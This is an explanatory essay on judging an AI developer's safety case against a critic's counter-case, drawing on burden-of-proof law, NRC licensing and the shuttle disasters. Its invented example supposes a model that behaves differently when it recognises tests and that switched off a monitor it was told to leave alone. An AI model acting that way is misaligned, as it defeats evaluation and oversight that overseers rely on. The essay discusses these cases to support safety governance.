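# Deciding between a safety case and an argument that the system is unsafe

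## What a safety case and a counter-case are, and what has to be decided

A safety case is a document in which a company argues, step by step and with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and aircraft. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have added them to their safety policies, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

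A counter-case is a structured, evidence-based argument that the same system is not safe enough for the same use. When a developer submits a safety case and a critic submits a counter-case, someone has to read both and decide whether to deploy the system. This might be a company's board, a regulator or an independent panel. Judging which case is better argued is not enough, because the developer has to support every step of a long argument, while the critic may need to refute only one. Refuting a step undermines the safety case but doesn't prove that the system is unsafe.

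The safety case grew out of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). Before safety cases, assurance mostly meant obeying specific design rules. The accidents raised the worry that a company could obey the rules without working out how its own plant might fail. A safety case requires the developer to explain why the outcome is acceptable, not just show that it followed good practice (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*).

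### The parts of a safety case

The argument in a safety case is structured as a tree. The top claim is that the system is safe enough. The sub-claims below it should together establish that claim, and the author keeps dividing them until each one rests directly on evidence such as a test report.

Hawkins works through a small example, a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Three terms in that claim need defining before anyone can argue about it. "Pump" means the model in a particular design document, "routine use" means what the user's guide describes, and "adequately safe" means that the designers have reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable (a standard British test, usually shortened to ALARP). The designers' hazard log has three entries: blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising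 too high, and infection. The top claim therefore has three sub-claims, one for each hazard, and each needs its own evidence.

The argument also depends on an easily missed premise, that the log is complete. If a fourth hazard exists, all three sub-claims can be true while the pump is dangerous. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want such premises written into the tree as "side conditions" with their own evidence, because the step from the sub-claims to the top claim is valid only if the list leaves nothing out.

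### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. Defeaters come in two kinds, and confusing them causes much of the difficulty in choosing between a safety case and a counter-case.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. In Hawkins's example, an engineer claims that a certain type of failure cannot happen in a system, but the records show that it already has. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, though the claim may still be true. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a tool that checks whether a system passed its tests. Its makers validated it thoroughly on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed. The tool may still work on the new version, but the old validation gives no reason to think so.

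Undercutting has a neat expression in probability. Write c for the claim, not-c for its negation and e for the evidence. One measure of how much e supports c, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(e given c) − P(e given not-c)] ÷ [P(e given c) + P(e given not-c)].

The result is near 1 when the evidence would be likely if the claim were true and very unlikely if it were false. It is zero when the evidence would be equally likely either way, and negative when the evidence points against the claim. An undercutting defeater moves the result towards zero. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against using numbers, and prefer to ask informally whether we would have seen this test result even if the system were unsafe.

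Omissions don't fit neatly into this scheme. In the pump example, experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, but the hazard log doesn't list allergic reactions. This omission undercuts the step from "the designers have dealt with every hazard in the log" to "the pump is safe". It would rebut the top claim only if someone also showed that allergic reactions are frequent or severe enough to make the pump unacceptable.

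Defeaters can themselves be defeated. One challenge to the pump's safety case is that users might modify the device, and the developer answers it with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. Hawkins lists four other ways to respond:

- change the system or the argument;
- supply reasons for confidence in a doubtful piece of evidence;
- show that the people operating the system will do what the argument assumes;
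- monitor for the problem after release.

So a long list of objections is not yet a successful counter-case. What counts is how many survive an answer.

### Where the idea of an opposing case came from

On 2 September 2006 a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in October 2009 that it was close to worthless. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) writes that the original manufacturers spent four years on it and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The engineers and crews who used the aircraft had no part in the work, and 40% of the risks were still open or badly handled at the end, including the one that caused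 the fire. He complained more generally that people writing military safety cases set out to argue that a platform was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and that the results tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies".

Haddon-Cave still saw a use for safety cases, and a competent one would, in his view, have saved the aircraft. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", to keep attention on managing risk, and having the armed services and their regulator write them in-house.

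Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, went further and examined the whole approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her best-known objection is confirmation bias, because someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and pass over the rest. In a 2014 mailing-list message, she argued that, by contrast, a developer who follows a process prescribed by the regulator has no chance to select what the regulator sees.

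That contrast seems too sharp, since whoever writes the prescribed steps can also overlook a hazard. Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate North Sea oil after Piper Alpha, similarly observed in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that prescriptive rules also amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe. But he accepted the worry about confirmation bias, and said it was why British and Australian regulators put so much weight on rigorously challenging the documents they receive. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, also call the confirmation-bias criticism credible. Nobody has good data on how much harm the bias does. As Wilkinson points out, major accidents are rare, and it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of everything else that changed in an industry.

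If the author of a safety case wants a particular answer, one remedy is to add a second author who wants the opposite one. Bloomfield and Rushby define the result, a countercase, as an assurance case for the negation of the top claim. They suggest giving the task to a separate team, whose different viewpoint might turn up objections the first team would miss. But a team working in complete independence may build an argument so unlike the original that its objections don't apply to it. They suggest starting by converting the safety case directly, looking for a defeater for each claim and treating each defeater that the developer says it has dealt with as a claim to reopen.

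Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to frontier AI in *Safety Cases*. They recommend that regulators review a "risk case" by third-party experts alongside the developer's safety case, in effect putting the AI system "on trial". The two sides would exchange several rounds of argument and meet in person, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration's expert advisory committees do. Regulators could pay for the critics' work, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the case against the system as into the case for it.

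Feakins and colleagues object to this proposal's origins. Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence and other authorities reviewed the idea and rejected it. Feakins and colleagues are right about this history, and Clymer and colleagues do use an old name for a new thing. But the ministry rejected a different way of writing one document, so its decision is little evidence about whether a second document by a hostile author would help. Feakins and colleagues have a more serious complaint about AI safety cases in general, that developers produce them at the point of deployment, when the design is already fixed. A counter-case produced at that point can stop a release or attach conditions to it, but it also comes too late to affect how the developer trained the model.

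### "Not shown to be safe" and "shown to be unsafe"

A decision-maker may learn very little about a system when a critic refutes its safety case. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 thread on a system-safety mailing list, pointed out that plenty of systems turn out to be acceptably safe in operation even though the arguments for their safety had many flaws, so it is often a mistake to infer that a system is unsafe because the argument for its safety is bad.

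After reading both documents, a decision-maker may be convinced that the top claim is true, convinced that it is false, or convinced of neither. Undercutting defeaters move a reader who believed the claim to being convinced of neither. Convincing the reader that the system is too dangerous takes rebutting evidence, and usually a lot of it.

A counter-case can therefore succeed by showing either that the developer has not established safety or that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a single strong defeater is enough to substantiate the counterclaim, much as an attacker needs only one weakness in a computer system. That is true of a rebutting defeater against the top claim, but not of an undercutting defeater, which leaves the claim and its negation equally unsupported.

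Whether the easier route, undercutting the safety case, is enough to block deployment depends on what the decision-maker presumes. Buhl and colleagues' account of safety cases assumes that a system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise, so a critic doesn't need to prove that it is dangerous. If the decision-maker instead presumed that the system was safe, the critic would have to produce evidence of unacceptable risk.

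### An example, and the possible verdicts

Suppose a developer wants to deploy a new AI model for six months, and its top claim is that the chance of the model causing a catastrophe in that time is below 0.1%. This claim follows the form used by Clymer and colleagues, who give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable threshold and describe a catastrophe as, for instance, billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues use a much stricter threshold in their own illustrative sketch. They treat a risk of one in ten million per year of an event with a thousand or more deaths as already unacceptable, which over six months is a limit 20,000 times stricter. Setting a risk threshold also doesn't determine how sure the decision-maker must be that the real risk is below it.

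The developer's argument has three sub-claims:

- There are two routes to catastrophe: people misusing the model, and the model acting against its instructions.
- Monitoring and access limits would stop anyone from misusing the model on a catastrophic scale.
- The model follows its instructions, as it did throughout testing, and will go on doing so in deployment.

One of the counter-case's three points is that the model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. This is an undercutting argument, because it weakens the evidence from the tests without showing that the model is unsafe. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a safe model would pass the tests 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. Passing is then good evidence of safety, with a score of about 0.65 on the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure. If an unsafe model would recognise the tests and so pass 90%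 of the time, the score drops to about 0.03, and the same results are almost no evidence of safety.

The critic also points out that the developer analysed the model one copy at a time and never asked what many copies working together might do. Clymer and colleagues treat such interactions as a separate step of the analysis, so a reader could fairly expect the safety case to include it. The critic has shown that the list of routes is incomplete, but not that groups of copies are dangerous.

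The last point is that in one test the model switched off a monitor that its instructions told it to leave alone. This rebuts the sub-claim that the model followed its instructions throughout testing, but it does not directly rebut the top claim, because one forbidden action in a test is compatible with a risk of catastrophe well under one in a thousand. The developer can replace the sub-claim with a weaker one, that the model rarely breaks rules and that other safeguards would catch it when it does. The decision-maker has to judge whether this weaker sub-claim is enough to support the top claim.

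Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as informing "go/no go" decisions, but a decision-maker normally has more than two options:

- Approve the deployment as the developer proposed it.
- Approve it with conditions, such as limits on use, monitoring, further tests or an expiry date.
- Delay the decision until the developer brings more evidence.
- Refuse.

Older industries routinely attach conditions to approval. Haddon-Cave cites two York University safety specialists, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who hold that no system is absolutely safe and that systems normally enter service with limitations. Clymer and colleagues want something similar for AI, where auditors would keep checking whether the safety case still holds and regulators could revoke approval.

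The type of defeater gives some guidance on the verdict. Doubt about the tests is a reason to delay if the developer could plausibly design tests that the model cannot tell from real use. The missing analysis of many copies could also justify delay, or approval on the condition that copies are not run together until someone has done the analysis. The disabled monitor is harder to judge. If the developer can explain why it was disabled, fix the cause and show that the fix works, approval with close monitoring may be reasonable. If nobody can explain it, more tests of the same kind may not help much, and the case for refusing approval gets stronger.

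## Burden of proof: who must show what, and who loses if nothing is shown

A decision-maker who has read both a safety case and a counter-case may still not know whether the system is safe enough, but must decide anyway. Rules about the burden of proof determine in advance which side loses when this happens. Most of the careful work on such rules comes from law, where "burden of proof" can mean at least three different things.

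### Three burdens

Prakken and Sartor (2018), in *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, define each burden by a question about some disputed point:

- Burden of production: who loses on the point if nobody brings any evidence for it?
- Burden of persuasion: who loses on the point in the end if the evidence is balanced?
- Tactical burden: who would probably lose on the point if the proceeding stopped now?

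The law assigns the burdens of production and persuasion, but not the tactical burden, which shifts between the sides as they reply to each other. *A logical analysis of burdens of proof* explains that the burden of persuasion matters only at the end of the proceeding. This burden also comes with a standard of proof, which Gordon and Walton include in *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010). Without a standard, it is unclear how convinced the decision-maker must be.

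The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on opposite sides. In an English criminal trial, a defendant who pleads self-defence has to point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then convince the jury that it was not self-defence.

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) notes that scholars disagree about how far these legal ideas apply to arguments outside court. The ideas fit a deployment decision fairly well because it has two sides, a deadline and someone who must decide. The main difference is that a jury has to convict or acquit, while a decision-maker can also delay deployment or attach conditions.

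The table follows an invented exchange between a developer and a critic. The developer wants to deploy a model for six months and claims that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%. The table assumes that each argument is as persuasive as it sounds.

| What has happened so far | Who loses now if the developer has the burden of persuasion | Who loses now if the critic has it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has filed anything | Developer | Critic |
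| The developer files test results and evidence about its monitoring | Critic | Critic |
| The critic shows that the model can probably recognise the tests | Developer | Critic |
| The developer disguises new tests as ordinary use, and the model passes | Critic | Critic |
| The critic shows that the model once switched off a monitor, and nobody can explain why | Developer | Probably the critic |

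The tactical burden shifts between the developer and the critic at every move when the developer has the burden of persuasion, but it hardly shifts when the critic has it. In the second case, doubt about the tests favours the developer, and even the disabled monitor may not be enough to change that.

The critic's remaining point, that the developer never analysed many copies of the model working together, raises the question of who must produce evidence first. If the developer had to produce evidence on every conceivable hazard, it could never finish its safety case. It seems more reasonable to ask the critic for some initial evidence, such as a report of copies of a similar model coordinating in a harmful way. The developer would then have to convince the decision-maker that the hazard is small enough.

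### Why the developer might carry the burden of persuasion

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, argue that companies building high-risk AI should have to show that they keep risks below limits set by a regulator. Their illustrative limits include one in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. (They don't attach a period to these numbers, and a regulator would have to, since one in 100,000 per month is a much looser limit than one in 100,000 per decade.)

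Their main support is precedent. Nuclear power and other mature high-risk industries already put the burden on the company. That is a good reason to copy them only if their reasons for doing so also apply to AI. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The developer creates the risk.
2. The developer holds most of the information about it.
3. The developer gains from deployment, while other people bear much of the possible harm.
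4. Those people cannot undo the harm afterwards.
5. So if the decision-maker remains unconvinced, the developer should lose.

#### Creating the risk

Refusing to deploy a model can also lead to deaths. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model would prevent 50 deaths a month by improving medical diagnosis, or 300 over six months, and that a catastrophe would kill 5,000 people. If the risk of catastrophe were exactly 0.1%, deployment would cause five expected deaths and prevent 300, so refusing would look like a terrible mistake. But the decision-maker is unconvinced that the risk is 0.1%, and above 6% deployment would cause more expected deaths than it prevents. Whether the benefits justify deployment therefore depends on how high the risk might be, which the developer has failed to establish.

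American nuclear policy shows that a government can give benefits more weight without shifting the burden of proof. A 2025 executive order directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security alongside safety, according to the commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). Applicants for a licence still have to prove their case. An AI developer could likewise include the benefits of deployment in its submission, with evidence for them.

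#### Holding the information

This is probably the best of the four reasons. A developer has the training records, the internal test results and the staff who remember what went wrong, and it can run new experiments on the model at any time. An outside critic may have none of these.

British law uses similar reasoning. Many duties under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 require an employer to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40, an employer on trial for breaching such a duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The prosecution must still prove that the employer left people exposed to a risk, but it doesn't have to show which precautions the employer could reasonably have taken. In *R v Davies* (2002), a defendant argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because the employer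 would itself know the relevant facts.

Section 40 is only a partial precedent. It applies in a prosecution, usually after something has gone wrong, and covers whether the employer could have done more. A safety case has to show in advance that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Outsiders sometimes know more than the developer. A virologist may know better which advice would help someone make a weapon, and a bank may know more about fraud. Their knowledge is a reason to ask them for evidence on those points, but not much of a reason to let the developer win when the evidence is balanced. Critics can produce evidence about the model itself only if someone gives them access to it.

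#### Gaining from deployment

The developer's profit from deployment is a weaker reason to give it the burden of proof than it seems. Users gain from deployment too, and a critic may work for a competitor. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check either side's evidence carefully, but it doesn't tell us who should lose when the evidence is balanced. The argument still has some force because the developer's investors agreed to risk their money, while the public didn't agree to any risk. It also seems fair that whoever expects the profits should pay for the tests.

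#### Harm that others cannot undo

The strength of this reason depends on how the model is deployed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within minutes, though it can't undo what the model has already done. Once a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can never get them back.

Delay can also do permanent harm, most obviously to patients who die waiting. Still, a decision-maker who delays can approve the system later, but one who allows a catastrophe cannot undo it. This is a reason to delay only if better evidence is on its way. Delay has the same effect as refusal if no evidence would ever be enough.

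### What if nobody can prove safety?

Critics of the burden often object that nobody can prove a system absolutely safe. Wasil and colleagues can easily answer that they ask for risk below a threshold, not zero risk. A harder objection is that nobody may be able to prove that the risk is below the threshold.

A developer that relies only on its record of trials needs about 3/p independent trials, all without a catastrophe, to be 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe per trial is below p. If each trial is a six-month deployment, a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 of them, and a limit of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000.

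Reactor designers have the same problem. As Wasil and colleagues mention, they must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. They can't test this by running a reactor for that long, so they combine failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts whose behaviour they know. AI models can't be divided into components with known failure rates, so Wasil and colleagues suggest using evidence from the model's behaviour, internal workings and training. They conceded in 2024 that research on models' internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that formal guarantees for frontier systems were rare.

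A strict burden of proof combined with a strict threshold might amount to a ban on the most capable models, without anyone having decided to ban them. Some people would welcome that, but anyone who wouldn't would have to accept a looser threshold or let developers rely on arguments that involve a good deal of expert judgement.

### Making the opponent produce something

The other practical worry is that opponents could raise more objections than a developer can answer. An objection can take a minute to write, possibly less with current AI tools, and a month to answer. If every unanswered objection counted against the developer, the outcome would depend on which side had more patience.

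The usual remedy is to leave the burden of persuasion on the developer and give the opponent a burden of production. The most fully specified working example is the contested licensing hearing at the NRC. The NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* places the burden on the applicant "or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. *§ 2.1117 Burden of proof* (2010), a companion provision for disputes over spent fuel storage, describes the applicant's burden as the "risk of non-persuasion" and requires whoever asked for a hearing to show that there should be one.

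An opponent must first show standing, meaning a real stake in the outcome, such as living near the plant. It must also file at least one admissible "contention". Under 10 CFR 2.309, a contention has to

- raise a specific issue of law or fact and briefly explain its basis;
- fall within the scope of the proceeding and matter to a finding the NRC must make;
- cite supporting facts or expert opinion;
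- show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by pointing to the passages in dispute or naming what the application wrongly leaves out.

The critic's complaint about many copies could pass a test like this, because it points to a specific omission and the critic could cite an expert on why that omission matters. A complaint that the developer hasn't proved the model is safe would fail.

The NRC adopted the requirements for supporting facts and a genuine dispute to prevent "intervention abuses", according to a 2013 NRC memorandum. These requirements don't shift the burden of proof to the opponent. According to an NRC summary, its Appeal Board held that opponents do not carry that burden, but that an opponent who gives a specific reason to deny a licence must bring enough evidence for a prima facie case, one that would succeed if nobody answered it.

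This filter can be severe. When an environmental group filed eight contentions in a dispute over a new reactor, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board (2009) admitted part of one, about what the company would do with low-level radioactive waste it had nowhere to send. Two years earlier, in a licence renewal at the Susquehanna plant, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board (2007) found that a local petitioner had standing but had submitted no admissible contention. Opponents do better across all cases. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the NRC expects about 15 proceedings a year to draw hearing requests, and expects to grant requests in about 60% of them and hold an evidentiary hearing in about a third. We can't tell from these rates how many of the rejected objections were bad ones, and how many came from people who couldn't afford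 an expert.

Deadlines affect the burden too. For proceedings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026, a new rule sets three tracks according to complexity and starts hearings once a board admits a contention, without waiting for NRC staff to finish their technical review. The NRC dropped its March proposal to make opponents submit more of their evidence at the outset. Gayed concludes that the rule adds "a clock, not a higher wall". That seems a little generous, because opponents still get 60 days to request a hearing in the most complex cases but only 45 or 30 in the others, and they may have to argue before they can read the staff's evaluation. A group with one part-time expert will find it harder to prepare the same case in half the time.

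### Yucca Mountain

The filter doesn't guarantee a manageable number of disputes. In June 2008 the US Department of Energy applied to build a repository for spent reactor fuel and other high-level waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state opposed it and could pay for lawyers and technical experts. In 2009 the licensing boards admitted about 300 contentions, most of them Nevada's.

The boards never got through them. Under a new administration, the department tried to withdraw its application in 2010, but a board refused. Money then ran short, and the board suspended the proceeding in September 2011, before holding an evidentiary hearing. A federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume its review in 2013, but the hearing stayed suspended even after the commission's staff completed a safety evaluation in 2015. The evaluation found that the design met most of the requirements, but the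 staff recommended against authorising construction because the department had not secured the necessary land and water rights.

Politics and money stopped the process before anyone decided whether the department had proved the repository safe or Nevada had proved it unsafe. Only the department, as the applicant, needed a favourable decision, so in practice it lost. Meanwhile the waste stayed at reactor sites around the country, which carries its own risks, and nobody had to write a safety case comparing those risks with the repository's. An AI regulator could face the same problem if it held up a new model while an older and worse one stayed in use.

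### When the burden flips and nobody notices

A rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer is of little use if the people making the decision forget it. The best-documented examples come from the American space shuttle program.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, held a teleconference with NASA about the launch of Challenger the next morning. The forecast was exceptionally cold, and the engineers worried that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would not seal properly. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the data. Hot gas had leaked past a seal on the 53°F flight, but also on a 75°F flight, so the link with cold was not obvious. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and recommended launch.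 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the Rogers Commission that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching Challenger was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice-president who changed his mind, gave a similar account. The same evidence supports opposite decisions depending on what has to be proved. Two ambiguous leaks were plenty of reason to wait if Thiokol had to show that the seals would work in the cold, but not if it had to show that they would fail.

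Better evidence existed in the record of earlier flights. The Rogers Commission looked at all of them, including those without problems, and found O-ring damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Nobody had put those numbers together that evening, when the engineers had a few hours to meet a burden of proof they hadn't expected.

The pattern recurred with the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers wanted to know whether there was a mandatory need for them. The engineers needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, and without knowing that, they could not demonstrate the need. They never got the pictures. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The investigation board described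 the engineers' position as "a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe".

Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, so the strikes looked like a maintenance problem. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who argued about Challenger that surviving a poorly understood danger before does not guarantee surviving it the next time.

We can't infer from these two disasters how often a flipped burden leads to the wrong decision, because investigators don't study the launches where managers overruled a weak objection and everything went fine. But we can see how the burden flips. NASA had a schedule and planned to go ahead, so the person who wanted to change the plan was asked for reasons, though nobody had announced a new rule. An AI company with an announced release date could easily slip into the same habit. One easy precaution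 is for the decision-maker to write down, before reading either argument, what will happen if it ends up unconvinced. Another, drawn from Columbia, is never to demand evidence from critics while denying them the means of getting it.

### Three hard cases

#### A system already in use

Once a system is running, someone has to act to stop it. The NRC's rule puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an order, so an official who wants to shut down a licensed plant would seem to have to justify doing so. This has some merit, because people rely on systems they already use, and an approval would be of little use if any doubt could cancel it.

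But the reasons for putting the burden on the developer still apply after release. The developer's information advantage even grows, because it now has records of how people use the model and how it behaves. The simplest way to keep the burden there is to give the approval an expiry date. Reactor licences expire, and an owner who wants another 20 years, as at Susquehanna, has to apply and carry the burden again. For AI models, the sensible period is probably months. Between renewals, a critic with credible evidence against a specific claim in the safety case could reopen that claim, and the developer would then have to defend it.

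#### A small update to an approved system

Repeating the whole process for every update would be wasteful. The NRC judges changes to an existing licence by the considerations that govern a new one "to the extent applicable and appropriate", but this wording leaves open who decides how much is appropriate.

The size of a change to an AI model is in dispute. A short round of extra training can alter the model's behaviour a lot, and test results for the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. So the developer should first have to show that the old evidence still applies. If the developer shows this, only the differences need new evidence.

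Small increases in risk also compound. If each of 12 monthly updates raised the risk by 10%, each increase might look negligible, but the risk after a year would be more than three times what the decision-maker approved. Comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version, instead of with the previous month's, would reveal the total increase.

#### Nobody files a counter-case

If the developer has the burden of persuasion, it should not win just because nobody argues against it. There may be nothing to object to, or the people who could object may have lacked money, time or access to the model.

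American reactor licensing used to have a check for this situation. From 1957, Congress required a hearing on certain reactor applications even if nobody contested them, and the NRC used it to confirm that its staff had reviewed the application adequately. The commission abolished that check in June 2026. Under the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the hearing is now a public meeting near the proposed site, about 30 days after the NRC accepts the application for review. Members of the public can speak for up to five minutes each, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). The meeting produces no findings or binding outcome, as opponents complain in TMIA's *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing*. It also takes place before there is a staff review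 to check.

The NRC argues that conditions have changed since Congress created the hearing. At that time, one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the industry was new and unproven. The regulator is now independent of the promoters and has almost 70 years of experience, and its staff still have to examine every application. That may be a fair argument for reactors, but without the hearing there is one fewer chance to catch the staff's mistakes in uncontested applications.

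It is a weak argument for dropping such a check on frontier AI. When a company's board decides whether to release the company's own model, the same organisation is promoting a new technology and judging its safety, which are the conditions that worried Congress in 1957. If nobody files a counter-case in that situation, the decision-maker should probably commission one and give its author enough access and money to do the job properly.

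## Standard of proof: how sure the decision-maker must be

Even if the developer has the burden of persuasion, two regulators could read the same safety case and counter-case, agree that the model is 80% likely to be safe enough, and still reach opposite decisions because one needs to be 51% sure and the other 95%.

### The legal ladder

American courts use three main standards of proof. In an ordinary civil case, such as a dispute over money, the plaintiff must prove the claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it is more likely true than false. Courts require "clear and convincing" evidence in some civil cases with more at stake, such as fraud and deportation. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt".

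A standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides, as Chief Justice Burger (1979) explained in *Addington v. Texas*. A Texas court had committed Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely after two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous. The US Supreme Court chose a standard between a preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It decided that the first was not enough to take away someone's liberty. It declined to require the second partly because the jury had to predict what Addington would do, as well as establish what he had done, and Burger doubted that a state could ever prove such a prediction beyond a reasonable doubt. He added that doctors and relatives would go on watching the patient and would have chances to correct a mistake.

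Both of Burger's reasons are relevant to AI. A safety case is also a prediction, so it may be impossible for any developer to meet a standard of near-certainty. And a lower standard is easier to defend if the developer can monitor the model and withdraw it when something looks wrong. This second reason doesn't apply once a company has published the model's weights, or if the first sign of trouble would be a catastrophe.

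Judges don't fully agree on what the three standards mean. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) surveyed 124 American judges, who on average put a preponderance at 54%, clear and convincing evidence at 73% and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 90%. Their answers varied most for clear and convincing evidence. In a 1971 survey, about a third of the judges who replied equated proof beyond a reasonable doubt with 100% certainty, which would make it impossible to convict anyone.

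### "Reasonable assurance" and "reasonably practicable"

Safety regulators mostly use other terms for the standard of proof. Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets a reactor operate, it must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger public health and safety. The NRC has declined to equate this with 95% confidence or any other percentage, and relies instead on technical judgement and compliance with its rules. This gives the NRC flexibility, but makes it hard for applicants and opponents to know how close they came to winning.

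ALARP, the British test in the insulin pump example, stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". The classic definition comes from the Court of Appeal's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An owner can justify leaving out a precaution by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the burden far outweighing the risk.

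The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies a precaution only if its benefits exceed its costs. ALARP may require an employer to take one even when the costs are higher, and the larger the initial risk, the more the costs can exceed the benefits. For major hazards, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* also subtracts the company's own gains from the cost of the precaution, such as lower spending on replacing damaged plant.

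Suppose (the numbers are invented) that another month of testing would cut the chance of a £10 billion catastrophe from 0.06% to 0.03%, reducing expected losses by £3 million. If the delay would cost the developer £5 million, ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours skipping the tests, but ALARP probably requires them, because £5 million is not grossly out of proportion to £3 million. If the delay would cost £500 million, the developer can probably skip them.

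ALARP is therefore neither a level of certainty nor a fixed limit on risk. A model could be well below a 0.1% limit and still fail because its developer left out a cheap safeguard. ALARP is a useful addition to a fixed limit, which gives a developer no reason to reduce risk further once it has met the limit. ALARP is harder to apply to new technology, though. HSE inspectors can usually compare an employer's precautions with established good practice, but frontier AI has much less of that than mining.

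### Why a decision needs two numbers

The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that the developer's claim is true. In the example from earlier sections, the developer claims that the chance of catastrophe over six months is below a risk threshold of 0.1%. If the standard of proof were 90%, the decision-maker would have to be at least 90% sure of that claim, which doesn't mean accepting a 10% chance of catastrophe.

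These are easy to confuse because both are probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the developer to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine. If the forecaster is wrong on one in 20 of the days when they predict sun, we should have 95% confidence in the forecast. This confidence depends on how reliable the forecasting is and is separate from what the forecast predicts, even when the forecast is itself a probability.

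A developer can often choose between defending a bold claim ("this model poses no cyber risk") with modest confidence and defending a weaker claim ("the chance of serious cyber harm is below 1%") with more confidence. The decision-maker therefore needs both a risk threshold, which defines what the developer must show, and a standard of proof, which defines how sure the decision-maker must be that the developer has shown it. Without a standard of proof, the decision-maker would have to approve any document with a low enough risk estimate, however poor the argument.

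A risk threshold and a level of confidence that the risk is below it don't fully limit the overall risk. Suppose the decision-maker is 90% sure that the risk is below 0.1%, as the developer claims. If the risk would otherwise be 0.2%, the overall risk is at most 0.11%. If it would otherwise be 5%, the overall risk could be as high as 0.59%. So the decision-maker also has to ask how high the risk would be if the developer's claim were false.

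### Deriving the threshold from benefits and losses

Decision theory offers a way to set the risk threshold. Let B be the benefit of deployment if all goes well, L the loss if it goes badly, and p the probability that it goes badly. Count refusal as zero. Deployment is worth it on average if

(1 − p) × B − p × L > 0,

which rearranges to

p < B ÷ (B + L).

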